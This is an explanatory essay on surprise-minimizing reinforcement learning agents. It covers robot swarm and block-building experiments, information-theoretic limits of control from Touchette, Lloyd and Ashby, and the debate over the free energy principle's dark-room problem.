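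A designer can also steer the result by fixing some of the forecasts. Kaiser and Hamann made the predictor always forecast neighbours directly ahead and behind. On a 20 by 20 grid, this raised the share of runs that ended in lines from 25% to 90%. When they fixed all 14 forecasts to match a line, every run produced lines.

The behaviour was duller in a more realistic simulation of ten wheeled robots, where most of the evolved swarms stopped or turned on the spot. Randomly generated controllers behaved in more varied ways. Constant sensor readings are easy to predict, and a robot in an uneventful arena gets them by doing very little.

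### Tidying and building

Kaiser and Hamann's group then added movable objects to their robot experiments. *An Innate Motivation to Tidy Your Room* (Kaiser, Lang and colleagues, 2021) describes an "area cleaning" scenario in which four real robots drove around an arena of 2.2 by 2.9 metres, strewn with small wooden cubes, while evolution ran on the robots themselves. One of the five runs, each about 65 minutes long, failed because of connection errors. In three of the other four, the robots pushed the cubes out of their way early on and ended up driving in circles in the cleared space. In the remaining run, they drove backwards.

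This is the closest physical machines have come to tidying up to avoid surprise. The tidying was limited because the cubes were too low for the robots' distance sensors, so a robot detected them only when it pushed against them. Avoiding surprise therefore favored clearing its own path, but not putting the cubes anywhere in particular. In simulation, some swarms left small heaps of cubes, but probably because a safety routine turned the robots away when they were pushing too many.

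Two other projects come closer to building. Kaiser (2022), in *The Predicting Swarm*, used the same method to evolve collective construction, in which simulated agents arrange blocks on a grid. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, rewarded a simulated robot arm for orderly arrangements of six blocks. Their reward is related to surprise minimization but differs from it because it ignores the agent's past. Under SMiRL, a neat row of blocks would earn little reward until the agent had seen it for a while, whereas a regularity reward is high from the start.

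The reward is the negative entropy of a description of the scene. The researchers take the horizontal offset between every pair of blocks, round it, ignore its sign, and count how often each offset occurs. Three scattered blocks usually have three different offsets, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the blocks stand in an evenly spaced row, two of the three offsets are the same and the entropy is 0.92 bits. In a tower, all three offsets are the same (zero), so the entropy is zero.

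When the arm could plan with a perfect simulator, it sometimes stacked all six blocks, a difficult task that nobody had set it. But leaving height out of the description had favoured towers. When Sancaktar and colleagues included height, a row on the table scored as well as a tower.

In the main experiment, the arm had to learn its own model of how blocks move. With regularity as the only reward, it tended to make something like a spaced row and then leave the blocks alone for the rest of the episode, so as not to spoil it. The researchers therefore added a novelty reward for actions on whose outcome several learned models disagreed. After this period of free play, they gave the arm specific tasks and let it plan with the model it had learned. The average success rates over five seeds were:

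| Task | Regularity and novelty | Regularity only | Novelty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three blocks | 75% | 64% | 40% |
| Pyramid of five blocks | 49% | 25% | 14% |
| Picking up and placing blocks | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Throwing blocks | 32% | 21% | 49% |

The combined reward worked best for building, while novelty alone worked best for throwing. Each reward led the arm to practise different things, and its model was most useful for those things. As on the treadmill, adding novelty helped by keeping the agent from settling too early for a modest kind of order.

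Sancaktar and colleagues also placed a finished pyramid of three blocks beyond the arm's reach and gave the arm loose blocks nearby. When it planned with the perfect simulator, the arm built a matching pyramid in 11 of 15 attempts. The reward led it to copy the pyramid because repeating a pattern already in the scene makes the whole scene more regular.

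## In what sense is control a reduction of entropy?

An agent that shuts a wandering cat in one room lowers the entropy of the cat's position. Engineers and physicists studied control in these terms decades before anyone trained a surprise minimizer. They proved limits on how much entropy a controller can remove from a system and on how much information about the system it needs to do so.

### Acting with and without looking

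The most general of these limits comes from Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They consider a system in an uncertain state X, with entropy H(X). A controller takes an action C, and the system ends up in state X′. The controller has removed H(X) − H(X′) bits of entropy.

Under open-loop control, the controller acts without looking, so its action doesn't depend on the state. A hand brake works this way, since it does the same thing however fast the car is moving. Under closed-loop control, the controller acts on a measurement. The mutual information I(X;C) states how much the measurement is worth:

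I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the measurement. Each reading triggers one action, so Touchette and Lloyd use the single letter C for both. Under open-loop control, I(X;C) is 0.

An open-loop controller, which acts without observing the state, can sometimes remove a lot of entropy. Suppose the cat is equally likely to be in any of the eight rooms, which gives 3 bits of entropy, and that it always comes when someone opens a tin in the kitchen. Opening the tin removes all 3 bits because it leads from many states to one, and the agent doesn't need to know where the cat was. An action that makes the cat move two rooms clockwise removes no entropy, because eight possible starting rooms lead to eight possible final rooms. If the agent already has a good idea where the cat is, an action with an unpredictable effect,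 such as startling it, adds entropy. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that an open-loop controller gains nothing by choosing its action at random, since no mixture of actions removes more entropy than the best single one.

### What a measurement is worth

Their main theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any one of its actions could remove without a measurement. Each bit of measurement therefore buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. The original proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as a closed whole whose entropy stays constant. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a simpler one:

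1. The measurement lowers the average uncertainty about the state from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C).
2. Once the reading is known, the controller's action is fixed, so it is in effect an open-loop controller facing only the states that fit the reading. Its action can remove at most ΔH_open more. For someone who knows the reading, the uncertainty about the final state is on average at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open.
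3. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain. That person's uncertainty is H(X′), so H(X′) has the same lower limit, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The third step also separates control from observation. If an agent peeks at a coin under a cup, its own uncertainty falls to 0, but the coin is as unpredictable as before to everyone else. Touchette and Lloyd count a reduction in entropy as control only if it holds for observers who know nothing about the controller, which requires the agent to act on the coin.

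The longer paper states that ΔH_open is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one. The theorem would otherwise be false. Suppose the house has four rooms and a bell on each floor. Each bell sends a cat on its own floor into the garden and doesn't affect a cat on the other floor. The agent can ring only one. If it rings without looking, the cat is in the garden half the time and otherwise in one of four rooms, so 2 of the original 3 bits remain and the agent has removed 1. If it first learns which floor the cat is on (1 bit of information), it can ring the right bell and remove all 3. One bit of measurement therefore adds 2 bits of reduction. This is possible because a bell is more effective on a cat already known to be on its floor, and the maximum over starting distributions accounts for that.

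The entropy in the theorem is uncertainty about the state at one moment, across all possible runs. For the patrol that always starts in the kitchen, it is 0 at every step, even though the visitation entropy is 3 bits. A visitation distribution over many runs is the average of the distributions at each step, and the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. If the theorem sets a lower bound on uncertainty at every step, the same bound therefore applies to the entropy of this visitation distribution.

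When a controller measures repeatedly, each measurement contributes only the information that the controller's earlier actions did not already imply (Cao and Feito, 2012, *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*). For example, if the cat sleeps all afternoon, a second look at it adds 0 bits.

### A coin and a faulty sensor

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that has two states, 0 and 1. The controller can leave the state unchanged or flip it. Neither action can remove entropy by itself, because each maps the two states to two distinct states, so ΔH_open is 0.

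Suppose that the coin is fair, with an entropy of 1 bit, and that the controller's sensor is wrong 10% of the time. The controller turns the coin over when it reads 1 and leaves it alone when it reads 0. If the reading is right, the coin ends on 0, whichever side it started on. If the reading is wrong, the coin ends on 1. The final state is therefore 1 with probability 0.1, and its entropy is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits.

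The controller has removed 0.531 bits, which is exactly the limit, because the measurement also carries 0.531 bits. Someone who knows the reading still has a 10% chance of being wrong about the coin, which is again 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

With a biased coin, the same controller falls short of the limit:

| Chance that the coin starts on 1 | Entropy before | Information in the measurement | Entropy after | Entropy removed |
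|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.358 | 0.469 | 0.253 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 0.115 | 0.469 | −0.183 |

The final entropy is the same in every row because it depends only on how often the sensor is wrong. In the last row, the coin was already more predictable than the sensor is reliable, so following the sensor's readings leaves the entropy higher than if the controller had left the coin alone. The theorem gives the most that information can contribute to reducing entropy, but a controller may waste some of that information or use it in a way that raises entropy.

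### Requisite variety

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had published a limit of the same form more than forty years earlier, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He describes regulation as a game on a table. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always picks the same column, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes.

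Suppose there are nine disturbances and three responses. Each outcome appears at most once in each response's column, so at most three of the nine disturbances can lead to it. The regulator therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below three. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby sums up as "variety can destroy variety".

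Ashby also gives the law in terms of entropy. In today's notation, with D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome, it is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

For the fair coin, D is the side it starts on and E is the side it ends on. The law then gives a minimum of 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits, as before. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

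Ashby extends the law of requisite variety to cases where part of the disturbance would not get through even without regulation. He subtracts a constant K from the right-hand side to represent this buffering, and K plays much the same role as ΔH_open. His example is a tortoise's shell, which blunts blows of every kind without any information about them. A fencer without armour, by contrast, has to watch the opponent and answer each thrust with a different parry. A popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, leaves K out. Heylighen and Joslyn point out in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001) that this version is false in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons of many kinds.

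A surprise minimizer is rewarded for something close to what Ashby calls good regulation. He imagines choosing which of two water baths to buy after testing both for a day against similar disturbances. An observer can't tell from the better bath's temperature record what the disturbances were. Likewise, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell from the flight whether it is gusty outside.

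### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, define a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. They chose entropy partly because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and in this sense the regulator is a model of the system.

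The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls when probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the action with the more common outcome (or towards either, if the two are equally common), so it isn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions taken in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy.

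The main criticism is that this doesn't establish the claim in the title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem shows that some good regulators are models, not that every one is. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this in their paper, describing the exceptions as unnecessarily complex. The theorem's definition of a model is also very weak. If opening a tin brings the cat to the kitchen from every room, the simplest optimal regulator opens a tin every time. Its mapping sends all eight rooms to one action, so this "model" contains no information about where the cat is.

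Researchers have tried to rescue the idea in two ways. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares Conant and Ashby's theorem with the internal model principle of control engineering, which requires stronger conditions but makes the stronger claim that a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Virgo and colleagues drop entropy and define regulation as keeping the agent and its environment within a set of good states. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new input. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's choice.

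So a surprise minimizer's success at keeping entropy low is poor evidence of understanding. SMiRL does have a density model, but the designers put it there to compute the reward.

### How much feedback an unstable system needs

A coin stays as the controller leaves it, but many systems drift away from any state unless something keeps correcting them. In such systems, every available action may increase entropy. ΔH_open is then negative, and the controller needs a steady supply of information just to keep entropy constant.

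Touchette and Lloyd tested this on the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which a number x between 0 and 1 becomes rx(1 − x) at each step. With r near 3.78, a small range of starting values widens by a factor of about 1.5 per step, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. Their controller kept x near a target by making small changes to r. According to the theorem, the controller can't confine x to a range narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its sensor. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, with a sensor that rounded x to a grid, the controller came close to this limit but never went below it.

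Control engineers have an exact result for linear systems, the data-rate theorem. Consider a quantity that grows by a factor a at each step, while random noise disturbs it and a controller pushes it back towards 0. The controller sees only one of M possible messages per step. If it knows that the quantity lies within a distance C of 0, the best use of M messages is to divide that range into M equal parts and report which part the quantity is in. The remaining uncertainty then grows by the factor a, and noise of at most B adds to it. After the controller's push, the quantity lies within a distance

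aC/M + B

of 0. If M is greater than a, repeating this leads to a stable range. If M equals a, the range grows by B at every step without end.

So if a quantity doubles at each step, two possible messages, or 1 bit, are not enough, because doubling adds 1 bit of uncertainty per step and removing it uses the whole message, leaving no capacity to deal with the noise. With three possible messages, the range settles at 3B. A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.5 needs only two, and its range settles at 4B.

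Real noise may have no fixed maximum, in which case a rare large shock can carry the quantity outside any range the controller expects. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that a number of messages equal to the smallest whole number above a is still enough, provided that large shocks are sufficiently rare. Their controller uses an occasional message to check whether the quantity has escaped. If it has, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the quantity again. Kostina and colleagues credit *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) with the result for the case where the number of messages can vary from step to step. Any average rate above log₂ a bits per step is then enough, so a quantity that doubles each step requires an average of just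 over 1 bit.

An agent that has to hold something unstable in place therefore has to keep observing it. This is a reason to expect that minimizing entropy will sometimes lead an agent to seek information. But the agent can stop observing if it can remove the instability. Keeping a loose cat out of the bedroom takes constant attention, but once the cat is behind a closed door, the agent no longer has to watch it.

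### Maxwell's demon

In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens or closes a small door between two compartments. The being lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, which makes one side hotter without doing any work on the gas. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, because the entropy of the gas falls.

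The demon is a closed-loop controller, since opening and closing the door at random wouldn't sort anything. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore limits the heat it can turn into work at temperature T to k_B T ln 2 per bit of information, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. As Cao and Feito recount, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit takes at least the same amount of work, and Charles Bennett pointed out that the demon has to erase its memory before it can start a new cycle. The demon therefore makes no net gain, and the second law holds.

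Rhinehart and colleagues use the demon to motivate building agents that gather information to lower entropy. The agent uses the door to collect all the particles on one side. Each particle then visits fewer states, so visitation entropy falls. The gas also gains free energy, F = U − TS, where U is internal energy, T is temperature and S is thermodynamic entropy. Free energy allows a system to do work. They treat this ability as a form of control over the environment, and expect agents trained to reduce the entropy of their beliefs to accumulate an equivalent ability in other environments.

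They say the thought experiment illustrates the connection "informally", and add in a footnote that their version is closer to Szilard's engine, a later device that sorts particles by position instead of speed. No proof supports the analogy, and it is hard to make precise outside physics. Touchette and Lloyd note that their theorem applies to heat and work only where thermodynamics links entropy to energy. A video game has a visitation entropy but no temperature, so lowering that entropy by 1 bit doesn't store any particular amount of energy.

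The analogy also has a problem within physics. Extracting work from the sorted gas requires letting it expand again, which raises its entropy. An agent rewarded only for low entropy has a reason to collect the particles on one side and keep them there, but no reason to use the free energy it has gained, which would be useful to an agent with some other goal.

### Fixing an outcome and choosing one

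Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy "a prerequisite to control" and say that control requires more. Entropy reduction remains central in later work such as *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022), which treats a sensor and actuator together as a device that reduces uncertainty about a system's state, and applies this to reducing drag in turbulent flow. In that application, the engineer has already decided which outcome is wanted. Entropy can't specify that outcome, because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on which outcomes they are.

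The coin's entropy can fall to 0 without the designer getting the desired result. Suppose the designer wants the coin to end on 0, but the sensor is wrong every time. The measurement still carries a full bit, since the opposite of the reading is always true, but the coin ends on 1 every time. Its entropy is 0, the same as with a perfect sensor. Virgo and colleagues' definition of regulation avoids this problem by specifying the good states in advance. If the good range for a thermostat is 19 to 25 °C, it succeeds when the room drifts between 20 and 24 °C and fails when the room is stuck at 40 °C, even though the stuck room has an entropy of 0.

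An agent that reaches the right outcome may have had no alternative, like the agent locked in a bare cell. Touchette and Lloyd define controllability separately from entropy reduction. They call a system perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible final state, some action is certain to produce it. A coin is perfectly controllable if the controller can leave it alone or turn it over, although neither action removes any entropy without a measurement. If the controller can only glue the coin down with 0 facing up, it removes a full bit of entropy from a fair coin without any measurement, but it can never produce a 1.

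Ashby makes the same distinction with two of his tables. In one, the regulator can force any of three outcomes, a, b or c, whatever the disturbance does, and Ashby calls this complete control. In the other, it can always force a, but some disturbances prevent b, and c never occurs. A regulator that always aims for a produces the same series of a's under both tables, with an entropy of 0. To tell the tables apart, an observer would have to know what the regulator's other moves would have produced, and empowerment depends on this kind of comparison.

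## Why would a surprise minimizer not hide in a dark room?

In a house where nothing happens, an agent can reduce its visitation entropy to 0 by sitting in one room. If sitting still is the best a surprise minimizer can do, the drive produces idleness, and the dodging and balancing in the experiments must depend heavily on the environments. Critics first raised this dark-room problem against the free energy principle, the neuroscience theory that inspired SMiRL. The theory's defenders have an answer, but it relies on built-in expectations, which SMiRL doesn't have.

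### Surprise measured against a model

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that a living thing can survive in only a few of the states it could be in. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) concludes that an organism can exist only if its behaviour keeps its surprise low on average. Surprise here is −log p(o | m), where o is what the organism senses and m is a model of what such a creature normally senses. Being out of water is therefore very surprising for a fish, even if the air is calm.

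An organism can't calculate this surprise directly, because it would have to add up the probabilities of everything that could have caused the sensation. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, argues that this is why the theory needs a second quantity. The free energy F is an upper bound on surprise that the organism can calculate from its model and its current belief:

F = −log p(o | m) + D.

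D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the organism's belief about the causes and the belief it would have if it reasoned correctly from the sensation. D is never negative, so free energy is never below surprise.

Suppose a cat is equally likely to be in the hall or the garden. An agent hears scratching, which has a probability of 3/4 if the cat is in the hall and 1/4 if it isn't. The overall probability of scratching is 1/2, so the surprise is 1 bit. If the agent ignores the sound and still believes the chances are even, its free energy is 1.21 bits. Updating its belief to 3/4 for the hall lowers free energy to 1 bit, and no further thinking can lower it. From there the agent has to act, so that it hears something more probable. (This free energy is a statistical quantity, distinct from the thermodynamic free energy that Maxwell's demon stores in a gas.)

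### The objection at full strength

Friston et al. report that friends and colleagues who hear this theory invariably reply that, if it is true, they should close their eyes or head for a dark room. Friston et al. partly agree, calling this a nice description of going to bed, but argue that nobody can stay there because the world has no permanent resting places. Dehydration or low blood sugar eventually produces surprising sensations.

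Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, don't accept that hunger solves the problem. They cite the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that a person lying in the dark can accurately predict that their hunger will get worse until they die. If an agent's only aim is to predict correctly, and it starves as predicted, it has no reason to eat.

An agent can also repair a failed prediction by changing the prediction instead of acting. A thirsty agent that predicted it would drink can find water, or it can stop predicting that it will drink, which is often easier. Curiosity doesn't fully answer the objection either. An agent might leave the room to learn things that improve its later predictions, but people also dance, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, and it is hard to see all of this as training in prediction.

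### A creature that expects food and movement

Friston's best-known answer appears in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), a written conversation with the information theorist Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark. Friston argues that the objection rests on confusing the entropy of sensations, which is low in a dark room, with their average surprise under the creature's model. The formula introduced for SMiRL, average surprise = H(d) + D, separates the two. In the dark H(d) is 0, but D is large if the model gives darkness a low probability. At a probability of 1/64, every moment in the dark produces 6 bits of surprise. A creature that predicts a stimulating environment therefore leaves. Friston counts cave-dwelling animals in the theory's favour, since evolution has fitted their models to caves.

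Friston is answering a dilemma Thornton poses at the start of the conversation. If the theory allows any model at all, the claim that agents reduce their surprise is true by definition. If it allows none, so that probabilities are just the frequencies of raw data, agents should go to the nearest dark room and stay there.

To illustrate the first half, Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimize surprise. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot expects crisp three-dimensional objects and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders off to a back room and looks at a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Predicting these behaviors requires knowing how each robot assigned its probabilities,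 as well as the principle itself.

Friston answers that evolution settles the question, because only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark objects that this presupposes a niche and a timescale, and that the same wood supports many different animals. Friston grants that "avoid surprise and last longer" is as circular as "the fit survive". In his view, the theory's content is its explanation of how organisms avoid surprise, including why they have to perceive.

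The distinction between entropy and model-based surprise refutes the claim that every surprise minimizer must hide, but expecting variety isn't enough to make a creature seek it. Suppose a creature's model gives the kitchen a probability of 1/2 and the hall and garden 1/4 each. If the creature divides its time in those proportions, its average surprise is 1.5 bits, but if it never leaves the kitchen, the average is 1 bit. When the probabilities of the places are fixed, the creature minimizes surprise by staying in the most likely one. For it to keep moving, its model has to assign a high probability to movement itself, so that staying put is improbable.

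Friston and colleagues had simulated such a case in 2009. Their agent's model predicted that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path that never exactly repeats. Without acting, the agent would have come to rest at a single point. Instead it moved along the predicted path and kept to it when an outside force pushed it. The researchers had given the agent great confidence in its predicted motion, so it corrected errors by acting rather than by revising its predictions. The simulation shows that a surprise minimizer can avoid coming to rest, but the researchers chose the expectation that made it do so.

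### Do the expectations do all the work?

Sun and Firestone concede that an agent will leave the room if it predicts that it doesn't stay in dark rooms, but they doubt that this explains anything. They compare it with the reasoning of the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour and said that people talk to themselves because they reinforce themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or empty. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that people dance because they predict they won't keep still.

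In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that useful predictions are optimistic and that agents hold them with varying precision, or confidence. A person's model can keep predicting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, so firmly that the person looks for food instead of revising the prediction. Some bodily predictions are firm from birth, habits become firm through repetition, and other predictions come from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily one. Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that once a theorist has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow, and that the theory makes testable predictions.

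In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) adds an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room. This "Homeostatic Room" meets every bodily expectation, yet people would still want to leave. Explaining this by saying that people also expect friends and hikes brings desires back into the theory, because these optimistic predictions are predictions of what people want. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out may ask friends to watch them, but a mechanism that makes predictions come true should lead them to drink more.

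Some later defenders concede part of this. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, call the process "wishful" but add that the wish can be for anything, including doom and gloom. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, thinks the dark-room objection fails because surprise is always relative to a model. But Lundh also quotes the reviewed textbook's claim that the model can't simply mimic the outside world and must specify the conditions the agent prefers. *From pixels to planning* goes further and interprets the logarithm of these preferences as value.

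So the defenders are right that the principle is consistent with an active life, and a fully specified model can be tested. But Sun and Firestone are right that the preferences then provide most of the explanation. Evolution is a reasonable account of where animals' preferences come from, but an artificial agent has no evolutionary history unless someone gives it one.

### Looking ahead with expected free energy

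Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, defend the principle in another way. An agent that wants little surprise over the long run, they argue, has to reduce its uncertainty now, even if this means more surprise at first. The agent therefore scores each plan π by its expected free energy G. With its signs made explicit, the form that Kiefer gives is

G(π) = E[−log P(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))].

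E is the average over what the agent expects to happen under the plan. P(o) is the probability the agent's model assigns to each observation in advance. It represents the agent's preferences, so the first term is high when a plan leads to outcomes the agent doesn't prefer. In the second term, Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the hidden state before the observation, and Q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. The average divergence between them is the information gain about the current state. The agent favours plans with a low G.

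Suppose an agent is in a dark bedroom and the cat is equally likely to be there or in the garden. The agent can stay in the dark, switch on the light or go to the kitchen, where there is food. Switching on the light yields 1 bit of information about the cat, and the other plans yield none. There are four possible views: darkness, the bedroom with the cat, the bedroom without it, and the kitchen. An agent with no preferences gives each view a probability of 1/4. An agent with a preference gives its preferred view 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The expected free energies, in bits, are:

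| What the agent prefers | Stay in the dark | Switch on the light | Go to the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The kitchen | 2.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Darkness | 1 | 1.58 | 2.58 |

Without preferences, the agent switches on the light purely for information. Friston has said, in a passage that Lundh quotes, that this is the first thing people would do in a dark room. But once the agent knows where the cat is, and if the cat stays there, the gain falls to 0. All three plans then score 2 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer the light to the dark. Information gain keeps an agent out of the room only while there is something left to learn. (It does avoid the noisy-TV problem, since random noise that reveals nothing about the hidden state earns nothing.)

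Preferences for the kitchen or for darkness don't wear off in this way. In the last row, 1 bit of information is too little to outweigh the preference for darkness. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* accepts this consequence, noting that a human wouldn't expect to spend long in a dark room "although a bat might".

Seth and colleagues write that the curiosity term arises naturally from the mathematics. Kiefer traces it to the use of Q(s | π), the belief the agent holds before it makes an observation. If G used the updated belief instead and the agent updated correctly, the information gain would cancel and only the expected surprise would remain. The formula adds a reward for learning that plain surprise minimization doesn't contain. When the agent can observe the whole state, the information gain equals the entropy of the states it expects to reach, which is close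 to what an entropy maximizer seeks.

Sun and Firestone also ask how far ahead the agent should look: a day, a lifetime or the history of its species. A terminally ill person who takes one last exciting trip has little time left to benefit from better predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They describe the free energy principle as a framework that generates hypotheses but cannot itself be refuted by a test.

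### An agent that gets used to the dark

*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* states that surprise "does not have to be learned because it defines the agent". In SMiRL, the agent has to learn surprise again in every episode. Berseth and colleagues contrast methods based on the free energy principle, which encode the task in a fixed "global prior", with SMiRL, which starts with no prior data.

SMiRL therefore cannot use Friston's 2012 answer. A dark room may be surprising at first, but as the agent records more darkness during the episode, D shrinks towards 0 and the room becomes the most familiar place. SMiRL is close to the agent in the second half of Thornton's dilemma, whose probabilities are the frequencies in its data. SMiRL's reward also has no term for information gain, so it needed an added novelty bonus to find the safe room in HauntedHouse.

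The remaining answer, from 2009, is that the world keeps disturbing the agent. Berseth and colleagues chose environments where this happens and compared SMiRL's estimated state entropy with that of random play and of the novelty seeker RND. In Tetris the estimates were 5.2 for SMiRL, 17.1 for random play and 18.6 for RND. Random play was enough to produce disorder, and an agent had to play well to prevent it. In the Atari game Berzerk the estimates were 177.1, 180.0 and 197.2, so SMiRL barely improved on random play.

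However, a large reduction in entropy doesn't rule out hiding. SMiRL reduced entropy most in Assault, where the agent hid but also shot well, and in Doom the first low-surprise state the agents found was the end of the episode. The safe room in HauntedHouse is a kind of dark room, and the researchers counted reaching it as success. Agents that see only part of their surroundings have also settled in empty rooms. The defence works only as long as the designer has closed every easy way to avoid surprise, or is happy for the agent to use any that remain.

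Hunger affects a SMiRL agent differently than it affects the agent in Klein's example. Suppose a SMiRL agent observes an energy gauge. As the agent starves, the gauge shows readings that are new in this episode. A model of transitions could predict each reading, but SMiRL's model ignores the order of events, so each one is surprising and the agent has some reason to eat. If the episode continues after the agent dies, the gauge stays at zero and that reading becomes familiar, while an agent that eats regularly keeps the gauge moving. In a long enough episode, starving therefore produces less total surprise than eating, unless the agent can hold the gauge perfectly steady.

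### Putting expectations in

A designer can also give SMiRL expectations. Before a game of Tetris began, Berseth and colleagues filled the density model's record with board states they wanted to see, which showed a box in one case and a checkerboard in the other. The agent then placed its pieces to imitate the pattern, with no other change to the algorithm. The evidence is slight, because they show pictures of the boards the agent reached but report no success rate, and they call the result a rudimentary form of imitation.

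The house with eight rooms shows why a seed acts as a goal. Without a seed, an agent using the add-one predictor accumulates about 35 bits of surprise by spending 100 steps in any one room, so it has no reason to prefer the kitchen to the bedroom. Suppose the designer starts the record with 100 fictitious steps in the kitchen. Spending the episode in the kitchen then produces about 7 bits in total, while spending it in the bedroom produces about 203, so an agent that starts in the bedroom has a strong reason to move. A designer could use a seed in the same way to make the agent seek a lit room or a dark one.

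But SMiRL keeps adding to its record, so the seed loses weight. If something traps the agent in the bedroom for 100 steps, the two rooms become equally familiar and the seed no longer gives it a reason to go back. To make the expectation last, the designer would have to use a seed much longer than the episode, or stop the model from learning. With the model frozen, log p(s) is an ordinary reward function that the designer fixed in advance.

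## What changes when the agent minimizes uncertainty about what it cannot see?

A designer can get a SMiRL agent out of the dark room by seeding its record, but this means choosing where the agent should go instead. Rhinehart and colleagues looked for a reward that would work without a chosen destination. Their agent, IC2, measures surprise on its beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts it can't currently see, so turning away from a disturbance should no longer lower its surprise.

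### Why looking away works

An agent that shuts itself in the kitchen no longer sees the cat wandering through the other seven rooms. The agent's observations then have an entropy of 0 bits, but if the cat is equally likely to be in any of those rooms, its position still has an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. When SMiRL fits its density model to observations, the agent has no reason to do anything about the cat.

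*The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and Restelli, 2024) derives bounds on how far observation entropy can differ from state entropy, and these bounds depend only on how observations relate to states. The paper studies agents that seek entropy, but a closed door is a bad case for either drive, because the agent's view of the kitchen contains almost no information about the cat behind the door. Friston and others published a proof in 2010 that the entropy of an organism's sensations limits the entropy of the hidden states behind them. As Rhinehart and colleagues point out, the proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and sensations, which no agent with a limited field of view has.

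An agent that has learned how cats move can keep a belief about where an unseen cat is. Once the cat is behind the closed door, a correct belief spreads out until it gives each of the seven rooms a probability of 1/7. If the agent is penalized for the entropy of this belief, not looking lowers its reward by 2.8 bits.

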